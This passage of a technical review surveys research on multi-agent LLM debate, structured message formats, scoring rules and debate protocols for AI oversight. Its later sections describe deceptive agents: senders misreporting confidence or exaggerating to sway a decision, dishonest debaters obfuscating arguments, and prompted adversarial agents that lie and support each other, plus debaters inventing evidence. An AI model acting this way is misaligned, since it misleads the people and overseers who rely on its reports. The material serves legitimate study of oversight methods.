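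Visible confidence also had no clear effect. In a regression on 745 results, it raised the share of roles that the group got right by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.0 to 5.6. This is compatible with the 3-point gain that Lin and Hooi found when they added confidence scores to a debate. The agents here also sent raw scores from 1 to 10, which were not adjusted for their past accuracy.

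The agents' behaviour depended heavily on whether they started in the majority. An agent in a correct majority stayed correct more than 97% of the time. In a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right 34.4% of the time and GPT-5-mini 30.0%, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite managed only 3.6% in one team. Better arguments seem to have mattered too. Most models were right over 90% of the time when they followed arguments that DeepSeek-R1 rated as sound, and less than 55% of the time when they behaved irrationally. But DeepSeek-R1 may have rated arguments as sound partly because it could see that their conclusions were right, which would account for some of this difference.

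### Giving up right answers

On ordinary questions, agents often fail to tell a good objection from a bad one. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, followed the procedure of Du and colleagues with groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Each test used 100 questions and five repetitions. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Here are four of the ten groups, with accuracy before and after debate in percent:

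| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across all ten groups and three benchmarks, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 cases. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell for every group, by an average of 3.4 points. On GSM8K, where an agent can check a calculation line by line, six groups improved and the average change was slightly positive. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error.

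Agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This count alone doesn't prove that debate misleads agents, because an accurate model has more right answers to lose, but group scores also fell, so the losses mattered. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

Deferring to two peers can be reasonable. If three agents are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, an agent that disagrees with the other two is right only 30% of the time. Deferring stops working when the peers are weaker or make the same errors, and an agent that defers by rule gains nothing from the arguments it has just read. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff for each right answer and should maximise it. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more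 of them.

What the agents are told to aim for together may matter more. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, asked pairs of different models to find mistakes in other models' responses. A judge that always sided with whichever agent was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better agent alone, so the pairs could have gained a lot from talking, but they mostly didn't. When agents had to defend opposite positions, they invented evidence and overstated their case, and four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points below their better agent alone on F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to missed mistakes. When agents sought consensus, they tended to repeat each other, and the pair scored close to the average of its members.

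Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Debaters who only want to win may settle into an equilibrium in which their messages carry no information about the answer, and debaters who only want to agree discard disagreements that would have helped a judge. A third protocol, in which agents try to supply what the other has missed, ranks highest in the theory. However, the proof uses the worst equilibrium for competition and the best for the other two protocols, so part of this ranking follows from the definitions.

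In the experiments, the collaborative protocol was the only one that beat the better single agent on average. It also made agents quote their evidence, had a program check that each quotation matched the source exactly, and asked agents to look for weaknesses in their own claims and state their confidence. Its success is therefore partly due to this structure. An exact match shows that a quotation is genuine, but it does not show that the quotation supports the claim. In Alqithami's tests, citations that were not checked for support gave no protection.

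### A study of 3,211 failed discussions

Benchmark scores show that debates fail, but they don't show when in the debate this happens. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on 7,300 runs on eight datasets, including medical questions, finance, ethics and programming. The agents used open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and runs were usually limited to five rounds. Of the 3,543 runs that ended in a wrong answer, 3,211 had lasted more than one round.

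GPT-5.4-nano summarised and labelled each of these failures, and the researchers built a taxonomy from the labels, again with help from models. A discussion could have several labels. Failures to recover from or correct a mistake appeared in 94.9% of the failed discussions, and faulty consensus or decisions in 83.4%. The most common detailed labels were a wrong framing that persisted after a correction (62.1%) and premature consensus (59.6%).

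For comparison, the researchers labelled 500 successful discussions from the six datasets that didn't involve programming. These are the percentages of discussions with each kind of error, with the failures weighted to match the same mix of datasets:

| Error | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35 | 35 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39 | 38 |
| Consensus or decision | 51 | 93 |
| Recovery or correction | 37 | 94 |
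| Persistent wrong framing | 8 | 60 |
| Premature consensus | 20 | 71 |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups make as many mistakes as failed ones but recover from them. This is plausible, but the labels are weak evidence for it. A discussion that contains a mistake and ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover, so a figure near 95% is little evidence about the cause. The two groups of discussions were also labeled with different prompts. The prompt for failures stated or implied that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successes didn't include the outcome.

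A smaller set of labels from the same study avoids this problem. For 152 questions, the researchers took one right and one wrong discussion and had another model label both without giving it the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 discussions, split almost evenly between right and wrong ones. Failed recovery after a disagreement, defined without reference to the right answer, was also split almost evenly. The wide gaps in the table may therefore be due in large part to telling the labelling model that the group had failed.

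Human checks don't remove this doubt, because the people, like the model, were asked what had gone wrong. On a sample of 200 failed discussions, the automatic labels agreed well with human ones (an F1 of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones), which shows that a model can apply a set of descriptions much as people do. Establishing that premature consensus causes wrong answers would require preventing it in some discussions but not others and comparing the results.

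Labelled errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. Errors of reasoning were more common in the first round, errors of consensus in the second, and failures to recover in later ones. Part of this order is inevitable, since agents can't agree too early until they have read each other's answers, but the large number of new errors after the first exchange is still informative.

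The recorded answers, which don't depend on a model's labels, are less discouraging. About a third of wrong initial majorities ended in a right answer, while 9% of right majorities ended in a wrong one. The final answer was right more often than the initial majority in five of the six datasets, all but ethics. Medical questions contributed an implausibly large share of the improvement, because their initial majority was right only 7% of the time, far below what guessing would achieve on ordinary multiple-choice questions. A right answer that began in the minority changed the outcome in 5.8% of all runs and failed to do so in 13.5%.

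Access to evidence had the largest effect of any design choice. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, retrieval reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% (95% interval for the reduction: 32.7 to 43.8 points). This result is much more reliable than the labels, because Pitre and colleagues compared otherwise identical systems on the same questions and scored them against known answers. Increasing the team from three agents to seven, giving agents roles and adding a supervisor did not significantly reduce failures.

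### Which failures a message format could prevent

In some of these failures, information was present in the discussion but had no effect on the answer. A message format could help with those failures, but not with ones where no agent had the needed information or thought to look for it.

| Failure | Could a structured message help? |
|---|---|
| A right minority view disappears | Plausibly, if a program keeps the claim and its evidence until another agent answers them |
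| Agents agree without new evidence | Plausibly, if a program checks the evidence before a belief may change |
| A conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence | Only if the format also records the reasoning step |
| Nobody has the necessary fact | No, the group needs a search or another source |
| All agents share a wrong framing | No |

Keeping a minority claim visible doesn't guarantee that anyone will weigh it correctly, and most minority claims may be wrong. Checks on unsupported agreement can also prevent corrections, as when Alqithami's contracts blocked many changes from wrong answers to right ones.

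Structured answers make it easier for software to detect problems in a debate early. Pitre and colleagues trained a small model to predict premature consensus one round ahead from only the agents' answers, their confidence and how both had changed. It had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.57 for a language model that read the whole discussion. A claim triple contains the answer and confidence that such a model needs. But premature consensus was about as common in discussions that reached the right answer as in those that reached a wrong one, so predicting it may not improve the answers unless the group can then find out which side is right.

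A shared framing is harder to detect, because the agents' messages may look consistent. Suppose a test fails because of a slow server, but every agent assumes that a commit is to blame. They might give commits X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a real test result attached. The probabilities add up to 1 even though none of the commits caused the failure. The free-text report on the failing test at least included a remark that the server was slow that afternoon, which the triple left out.

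## Direct comparisons of structured and free-form messages

An experiment that tests whether structured messages make a group of agents more accurate should change only the message format. The structured and free-form groups should have the same models, evidence, number of model calls, number of tokens, and rule for turning their messages into an answer.

The number of model calls matters because each extra answer gives a group another chance to be right. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents debated for three rounds, using nine calls. Across 23 models, the debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA, but it had no advantage over a majority vote among nine independent answers. In *MADIAVE* (2025), however, where GPT-4o agents inferred implicit product attributes, a debate of ten calls beat a vote among ten answers.

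*Think More or Read More?* (2026) points out that message length matters because reading and reasoning share the same limited space. If an agent has room for 4,000 tokens, reading four 500-token free-text messages leaves 2,000 for reasoning, while reading four 50-token triples leaves 3,800. A group that uses triples could therefore do better simply because its agents reason for longer. That would be a benefit, but it would not show that triples convey information better. An experiment could separate the two effects by running one comparison with equal total tokens and another with equal room for reasoning.

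Researchers can easily use different rules for choosing the final answer by accident, as in ConfMAD, where only the debate without confidence scores ended in a vote. They could avoid this by asking the agents in both groups for a final answer and a confidence score, then using the same formula to choose each group's answer.

### The closest match to claim triples

A limited search of preprints found no study that compares claim triples with free-form debate on these terms. The closest it found was *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026), which uses a format for medical questions called the Grounded Debate Protocol. Each message pairs a claim with a ground (a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline) but has no confidence field. After reading the others' messages, an agent states whether it agrees with, disagrees with or extends a particular claim, and must give a separate ground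 for any disagreement.

Three agents answered each question, read each other's messages once and voted. The structured and free-form groups used the same model, number of calls and voting rule, and the structured messages were only about 9% longer. But only agents in the structured group were told not to change their answers unless they saw a stronger ground or found an error in their own reasoning, so the format was not the only difference.

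Wang and Yang measured whether agents that agreed on an answer also agreed on the reasons. In their example, three agents correctly recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give mutually incompatible explanations of how it works. A vote would count this as unanimous support. To detect such cases, a program split each agent's text into steps, matched each step with the most similar one from another agent, and averaged the similarities.

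In the free-form debates, the similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.79 on 500 exam questions and from 0.80 to 0.77 on 499 questions from a second set. In the structured debates, it rose from 0.84 to 0.91 on both sets.

This does not show that the structured groups were right more often. Agents that must respond to each other's claims tend to repeat each other's words, which raises the similarity score. The structured messages were also more alike than the free-form ones before the agents had read anything, so the template itself seems to account for part of the difference. Three people's ratings of 50 pairs of explanations correlated with the score at only 0.31. If the agents' reasons became more alike because they copied each other, their agreement would be weaker evidence than before.

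Other designs change much more than the message format. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes a system with 14 message types, such as "propose", "challenge" and "ground", together with four roles, five phases and a shared workspace. On 40 non-routine tasks, the system scored 0.95 points higher than unstructured debate (95% interval: 0.41 to 1.54). However, a single agent scored 0.60 points higher than the system overall, and the system used about 62 times as many tokens. Prakash could not separate the effects of the components, so the message types may have contributed little to the advantage over debate.

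*MASBench* (2026) includes a switch that replaces free text with a three-part message. The language model writes only one part, a sentence, and software rejects messages with invented quantities or unsupported coordinates. Turning on the switch therefore adds checks as well as structure.

### MAS-PromptBench

Bai and Shi compared free-form messages with the two structured formats from their film-maker example, keeping the task, the agents' roles, the number of agents and the scoring rule the same. In the semi-structured format, agents fill in the labelled slots, including evidence and confidence, in their own words. The structured format puts similar fields into JSON, a standard notation for machine-readable records, and limits the values more tightly.

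Every agent was a copy of Qwen3.5-9B with its private reasoning switched off. The agents worked in four arrangements: independently with a vote at the end, in a chain, under a coordinator, and in a group where all agents exchanged messages once. The tasks were multi-document questions from HotpotQA and programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

The main purpose of the benchmark is to test prompt optimizers, programs that rewrite the agents' instructions and keep a new version if it does better on practice questions. With GEPA, a larger model reads records of the agents' work and revises one agent's instructions at a time. MIPRO tries combinations of new instructions and worked examples. Both used 25 questions for training and 25 for validation. These are the average percentages of right answers over the four arrangements:

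| Prompts | Benchmark | Free-form | Semi-structured | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | HotpotQA | 26.8 | 20.8 | 22.3 |
| Default | LiveCodeBench | 15.5 | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Default | Both | 21.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| After GEPA | HotpotQA | 28.5 | 27.0 | 28.8 |
| After GEPA | LiveCodeBench | 17.0 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| After GEPA | Both | 22.8 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| After MIPRO | HotpotQA | 27.0 | 30.8 | 31.8 |
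| After MIPRO | LiveCodeBench | 15.5 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| After MIPRO | Both | 21.3 | 23.4 | 24.1 |

With the default prompts, free-form messages did best overall, mainly because of HotpotQA. Communication can't explain the whole gap, because independent agents, which never read each other's messages, still averaged 22.0% with the free-form format and 17.0% with the structured one. The gap was smaller (20.8% against 18.2%) in the other three arrangements, where messages reached other agents. Either the structured format made it harder for an agent to produce its own answer, or the difference is noise.

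Bai and Shi emphasise that optimization helped structured messages most. GEPA raised their average score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.6 for free-form messages. But structured messages started 3.3 points behind and were still 0.6 behind after GEPA, so their larger gain may reflect their lower starting score.

Chance can also inflate such gains. Under a coordinator, the structured group solved only 10% of the LiveCodeBench problems with the default prompts, while every other default score on that benchmark was between 12% and 18%. If the 10% score was partly bad luck, it would probably rise in a second run with the same prompts.

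After MIPRO, structured messages scored 2.9 points higher than free-form ones. About two-thirds of this lead comes from one HotpotQA result, in the setup where all agents exchanged messages. There, the structured group's score rose from 28% to 48%, while the free-form group reached 33%. MIPRO may suit structured messages because its worked examples show agents how to fill in the form, but one large increase is weak evidence for that.

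The paper does not give the number of test questions. HotpotQA scores come in steps of one point and LiveCodeBench scores in steps of two, which suggests 100 and 50 questions. If that is right and the eight scores behind each overall average are independent, a 3-point difference between two averages is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The paper also reports no attempt to equalise token use.

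Some of the improvement may come from how agents word their answers. HotpotQA accepts only answers that match the reference wording, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation. One optimized prompt tells agents to write "Cincinnati metropolitan area" instead of "Cincinnati", which can raise the score without improving how agents share evidence.

### Delivering and copying messages

*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) tests how agents relay messages, using a puzzle in which each agent holds an encrypted text and the decoder for another agent's text. Each agent must get its text to the right decoder and receive the result, but it can write only to its neighbours in a fixed network, so the agents in between may only have to pass a message on. In the strict version, agents choose among three message types with fixed fields: a request to decrypt, a decrypted reply, and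 an instruction to forward a text. In the other version, they write free text.

In tests with 25 agents, averaged over four network shapes, free text raised the success rate of seven of the eleven models and lowered that of four. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 82.5% with strict messages to 97.3% with free text, while Gemma4-31B fell from 93.5% to 86.5%. Two of the four models that declined almost always failed with either message type. Each condition had only three runs, and their results could differ widely. In the star-shaped network, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 39% with free text, with a standard deviation of 53 points.

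Strict messages did not reliably reduce the number of calls either. In the chain, GLM-5.2 made 1,248 calls with strict messages, twice the theoretical minimum, because it kept repeating messages. With free text it made 573. In the ring, free text took more calls, 947 compared with 729 for strict messages.

These results show that a fixed set of message types doesn't guarantee reliable delivery. The puzzle doesn't test whether fixed types help agents judge claims, because the agents don't have to weigh evidence and a tool confirms each decrypted text.

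In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) studied how well agents preserve facts when they copy them. A handover note with 12 facts went from agent to agent, and each agent rewrote it in a required format before sending it on, for six rewrites in all. The five formats were free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact, JSON with six fixed headings, key-value lines, and triples. The triples had the form "subject, relation, object", without confidence or evidence, so they were not claim triples.

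With a strong commercial model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, the format mattered a great deal:

| Format, small model | Facts left after one rewrite | After six |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with the instruction | 96.2% | 81.7% |
| JSON | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| Key-value lines | 76.5% | 62.3% |
| Subject–relation–object triples | 81.9% | 61.2% |

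The small model lost a fifth of the facts when it first converted the note to JSON, but few after that, perhaps because every fact then had a fixed place. Prose with the instruction kept many more facts at first and was still ahead after six rewrites, though it was losing them faster. With the strong model, this prose also used 26% fewer tokens than JSON.

Zeng also replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway through the series of rewrites. The wrong name was still there after three more rewrites in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. It could not have been corrected in any format, because nothing else in the note indicated the right name. Agents would presumably pass on a claim triple with a false proposition just as reliably.

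### What a form costs the agent that fills it in

Researchers disagree about whether a required format makes models reason worse. Zeng summarises studies in which rigid schemas lowered accuracy, but notes that the size of the effect depends on the prompts. Other studies found that compact formats could cut agents' token use by up to 72.7% with similar accuracy.

One possible cause is the order of the fields. A language model writes from beginning to end, so a form that puts the conclusion first makes the model commit to an answer before writing out its reasons. In Bai and Shi's published example, the free-form message states where the two film-makers came from and then concludes that they share a nationality. Both structured versions put that conclusion in a summary before the evidence, and the JSON version also gives the confidence before the evidence. This order could have mattered because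 private reasoning was switched off.

The largest recent comparison tested tool calls rather than messages between agents. Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated an earlier study with 14 models. Each model read a message from a customer or client and chose which tools to use, either by making a standard structured call or by writing "yes" or "no" beside each tool in a list. The models chose exactly the right tools in 62.3% of trials with the list and 47.4% with structured calls.

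But 627 of the 755 failed structured calls came from two models, one of which has no built-in support for them. Somma and colleagues counted both models' structured accuracy as zero. Among the other twelve models, the list's average advantage was about 8.5 points. The list also began with a line for thinking and made the model consider every tool in turn. Either feature could have helped, even if plain language made no difference.

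A model's strength doesn't reliably predict whether it benefits. Among three models that were strong in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.1 points higher with the list and GPT-5 scored 1.6 points higher, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which some data were missing, scored 33.7 points lower. Training on a particular kind of structured call may matter more than general ability. *Notation Matters* (2026), which compared JSON with two more compact notations for tool data, likewise found that a notation's effect varied about as much between models as between notations. Zeng's results are consistent with weak models suffering most, but that experiment compared only two models, which differed in more than size.

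Format can also affect how well a model uses what it reads. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model that screened coding agents' work for data leaks was 6.1 points more accurate with its rules in prose than with the same rules in JSON, although it raised fewer false alarms with JSON. Those rules were instructions, and format may affect a model differently when it reads evidence from another agent.

The usual remedy is to let the agent reason freely and then fill in the fields, either at the end of the same reply or in a second call that receives only the finished reasoning. Either way, the other agents read only the short message. The limited search found no experiment that tests this remedy in isolation. The thinking line in Somma and colleagues' list is consistent with it, but their structured version had no such line, so the study does not establish whether adding one would have closed the gap.

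Reasoning first also can't prevent every loss. Zeng's small model was given the complete note and a task that required no reasoning, but it still dropped facts when it filled in the JSON. For a model that weak, a program should copy the evidence into the message wherever possible. A schema also doesn't automatically make messages short. In Prakash's tests of the LLM Delegate Protocol, wrapping ordinary wording in JSON saved only 7% of the tokens, far less than specialised fields did.

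### Keeping some of the full text

A group can shorten its discussion by passing on fewer messages instead of shortening each one. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which a separate model chooses which messages the agents read. The model looks for answers that differ most from each other and from the majority, and returns only the numbers of the chosen messages. A program then forwards those messages unchanged. Each one carries an uncertainty score based on token probabilities, and the agents also see the previous majority answer.

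In one arithmetic problem, two agents answered 117 and a third correctly answered 124. In an ordinary debate, the group settled on the majority's wrong answer. With the filter, the third agent's reasoning remained visible and the group settled on 124.

Nguyen and colleagues tested groups of four agents on six benchmarks. The averages, in percent, are for debates in which every agent could read every other agent's messages unless the filter removed them:

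| Model | Ordinary debate | Majority vote | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9 | 49.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3 | 61.4 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 72.2 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

The filtered debate did best with every model, but the methods used different amounts of computation. The filter adds a model call, while the vote used only the agents' first answers. The debate scores are also the better of two rounds, chosen after the fact, which favours debate over voting. The filter removed fewer messages than its purpose suggests, keeping 68% to 94% of them with four agents, depending on the model and task.

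Forwarding the original text seems to have helped accuracy. When the filter wrote out the messages to keep instead of listing their numbers, accuracy on arithmetic fell from 74.7% to 57.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 79.7% to 74.0% for Qwen2.5-3B. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent formatting and lost information. A claim triple is also a rewritten message, so small models might lose information in the same way, though here the filter did the rewriting, not the agent that had found the evidence.

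Another compromise is for the sender to store its full report and send a triple that includes a pointer to it. If the receiver needs more detail, it follows the pointer, and a program returns the stored text without calling the sender's model again.

Suppose five agents each have a 400-token report and a 40-token triple. If everyone reads everyone else's report, the group reads 5 × 4 × 400 = 8,000 tokens. Reading only the triples takes 800. If receivers open the report behind one triple in five, they read another 4 × 400 = 1,600 tokens, for a total of 2,400.

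The search found no test of this arrangement either. The nearest result is from Chu and Shen, whose Qwen models always found the right entry in the repair manual when the agent with the error code could ask for it. But that agent could identify exactly what it was missing, while a receiver of the triple about commit X has no sign that the full report mentions a slow server. A program could open reports automatically when two claims conflict or when the group is about to act on a claim, but it would still miss a caveat behind an undisputed claim.

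### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | What varied | What stayed the same | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and Shi, default prompts | Free-form, semi-structured or structured messages | Model, tasks, roles, number of agents, scoring; not tokens | Free-form, by 2.5 to 3.3 points; could be chance |
| Bai and Shi, optimized prompts | The same, plus instructions tuned separately for each format | The same, plus the optimizer's settings | Free-form with GEPA, structured with MIPRO; small differences |
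| Wang and Yang | Claim, ground and stance fields, plus a rule on changing answers | Model, calls and vote; tokens within about 9% | Structured, on similarity of reasons rather than accuracy |
| Prakash, typed deliberation | Message types, roles, phases and workspace together | Tasks | Structured over free debate on non-routine tasks; a single agent over structured overall |
| Kostromin and colleagues | Typed or free-text messages | Model, network and routing task | Free text for seven models, typed for four |
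| Zeng | Five formats for copying facts | Model, facts, number of rewrites and grader | Almost no difference with a strong model; instructed prose with a weak one |
| Somma and colleagues | Structured tool calls, or a yes-or-no list with a thinking line | Models, scenarios and grading | The list for 11 of 14 models; not a test of messages between agents |
| Nguyen and colleagues | All messages, or a filtered selection with added scores and the last vote | Models, number of agents and rounds; not calls | The filtered selection, on average |

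## Senders that may mislead and how their claims can be checked

The pooling formulas depend on senders reporting what they believe. Suppose three agents start at even odds about whether a machine has a fault. Two have sensors that are right 70% of the time, and when both sensors signal a fault, each agent reports a 0.7 probability of one. The third has no sensor and reports 0.01 to keep the machine running. Adding the log-odds gives 0.85 + 0.85 − 4.60 = −2.90, or a probability of 0.05. A majority vote would have come out two to one for a fault, because each agent's vote counts equally whatever confidence it reports.

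A group that pools probabilities needs protection against false reports. It can reward honest reports, have agents expose each other, learn which agents to distrust, or check the evidence itself.

### Rewarding honest numbers

A proper scoring rule is a way of marking probability forecasts under which the sender gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. Log loss is one such rule and the Brier score, with its squared differences, is another. If a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, a sender that believes the probability is p and reports q expects a Brier penalty of

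p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) is the same whatever the sender reports, so the penalty is lowest when q = p. A sender that believes 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 if it reports 0.8, 0.196 if it reports 0.99, and 0.25 if it reports 0.5.

The penalty has to use the squared difference between report and outcome. With the absolute difference, the same sender would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 for reporting 1, so it would do best to claim certainty.

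The score also has to influence the sender's behavior. Zhu and colleagues did this by training models on a reward based on log loss. Just mentioning a payoff in the prompt may have little effect, as Wynn and colleagues found when they offered agents one for right answers.

Scoring a claim fails if nobody learns whether it was true. For example, a team might undo commit X and rewrite the failing test on the same day, and never find out whether X caused the failure. The team could instead score the claim against the group's final conclusion, but then senders would get the best scores by predicting what the others will say.

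Scoring also fails if the sender cares more about the decision than about its score. Suppose the receiver undoes commit X whenever an agent reports a probability of 0.7 or more that X is to blame. The sender wrote commit Y and wants the receiver to blame X, but believes the probability is only 0.6. Reporting 0.7 raises its expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.25, so it will exaggerate if undoing X is worth more than 0.01 to it. The added penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a sender whose belief is just below a decision threshold can change the decision with very little added penalty.

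The score depends only on the reported confidence, so a sender can honestly report 0.8 and attach a misleading evidence summary without lowering its score.

### Debate as a safety method

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their human judges and may not be honest. Two systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and one's gain is the other's loss, so a debater that spots a false claim by its opponent has a reason to expose it. The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits, and debate in natural language was still only a proposal.

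The judge can check a disputed claim without understanding the whole question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one debater has written a large change to a program and the other, the critic, looks for faults in it. The critic says that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first debater traces the function, the critic disputes a call to a software library, and the first debater cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the program.

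A dishonest debater can break a simple question into parts that nobody can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and explain it with an example from Barnes (2020). Take a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither can tell which. The honest debater has to challenge one, and will probably pick a range that contains no factor.

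In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can check, so they can no longer focus on just the disputed step.

### Prover-estimator debate

The newer protocol keeps the zooming in but changes the roles. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, an estimator gives them probabilities, and the prover chooses which subclaim to examine next. Here is a small debate about the failing test:

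1. The prover claims that commit X causes the failure, and the estimator puts the probability at 0.5. A random draw with that probability decides whether the prover gets an opening reward of 1/4, so it earns 1/8 on average.
2. The prover says that 0.5 is too low. It names two subclaims that together would establish the claim: the test passes on the commit before X, and the test doesn't fail at random.
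3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination: 0.5 that both subclaims are true, 0.2 that only the one about the earlier commit is, and 0.3 that only the one about randomness is. The subclaims therefore have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8.
4. A random draw picks one of these combinations. The prover earns half the difference between the result (1 if both subclaims hold, otherwise 0) and the estimator's original 0.5. On average this is zero, because the estimator has been consistent. If it had given 0.7 to "both are true", the prover would have earned 0.1 on average for noticing the mismatch.
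5. The prover picks the subclaim about the earlier commit and says that 0.7 is too low. A human judge finds that the subclaim is true, so the prover earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In a longer debate, the agents repeat steps 2 to 4 on the chosen subclaim, with larger rewards each time, before the judge decides.

The trick with the prime number now gains the prover nothing on average. The estimator runs the quick test and gives the claim a probability of 0. It then gives each of the ten ranges a 0.9 chance of being empty and no chance that all ten are empty, which is consistent with its first answer. The prover has to pick a range and say whether 0.9 is too high or too low, without knowing which. If it says "too low" and the judge could settle the matter, it would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, which averages to zero.

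The main theorem covers debates with d levels of subclaims. An honest prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does, provided that it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce by doing more computation. A developer who trains agents this way can therefore tell from the prover's average reward whether it has learned to answer correctly. In the small debate, ρ is 2 and d is 1, so an honest prover is sure of at least 1/4 on average. It earned 0.425 because the estimator was too doubtful.

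An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, even if the errors combine in the worst possible way. A conclusion that needs two subclaims to be true has a ρ of 2, and one that needs fifty has a ρ of 50. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. A quarter of the studies that found it effective would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

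The protocol may reject a correct argument with fifty delicate steps because it can't distinguish such an argument from a false one of the same kind. The limit on dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting arguments. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in the main theorem, which the 2026 revision corrects.

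The amount of computation the estimator needs could be a practical obstacle. The theorem's bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about 260,000 for six subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The messages in this protocol are much like claim triples without the evidence, except that an opponent, rather than the agent that made the claim, gives the probability. Unlike a scoring rule, the protocol works even if nobody ever learns whether the main claim is true, as long as a judge can settle one small part of it. But the theorem, too, assumes that agents want the reward, so it doesn't cover an agent willing to lose the debate to get commit X undone.

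### Learning which agents to distrust

A group that can't reward its members can still learn from their records. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) describes a method called Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation. Three agents discuss a question, and each message proposes an answer, challenges another agent's answer or concedes to it. A program then ignores the text and counts only who supported or opposed which answer.

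The program learns each agent's reliability from about 25 questions with known answers. In the simplest case, an agent's weight is the log-odds of its being right, which is negative if it is wrong more often than right. Suppose two agents with a reliability of 0.2 say a claim is false, and one with a reliability of 0.6 says it is true. The odds that the claim is true are 1.5 × 4 × 4 = 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96, even though most of the agents said it was false.

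Stan and Napoletano tested this with language models whose prompts told them to argue for wrong answers, support each other and blend in. They gave a wrong answer in 87% to 100% of cases. The table shows the percentage of right decisions on true-or-false claims:

| Method | No adversary | One of three | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4 | 57.3 | 36.9 |
| A model reads the arguments and writes an answer | 71.8 | 56.1 | 48.3 |
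| Bayesian method, one reliability per agent | 75.1 | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| Bayesian method, with each agent's pattern of errors | 75.8 | 81.2 | 89.2 |
| Logistic regression on the same counts | 75.1 | 81.4 | 86.5 |

The group could be more accurate with two adversaries than with none, because an agent that is nearly always wrong reveals the right answer. A real liar would probably be harder to use this way. If an agent answers honestly on the 25 questions and starts lying afterwards, the method fails until someone refits the weights. It also works poorly if different agents lie on different questions.

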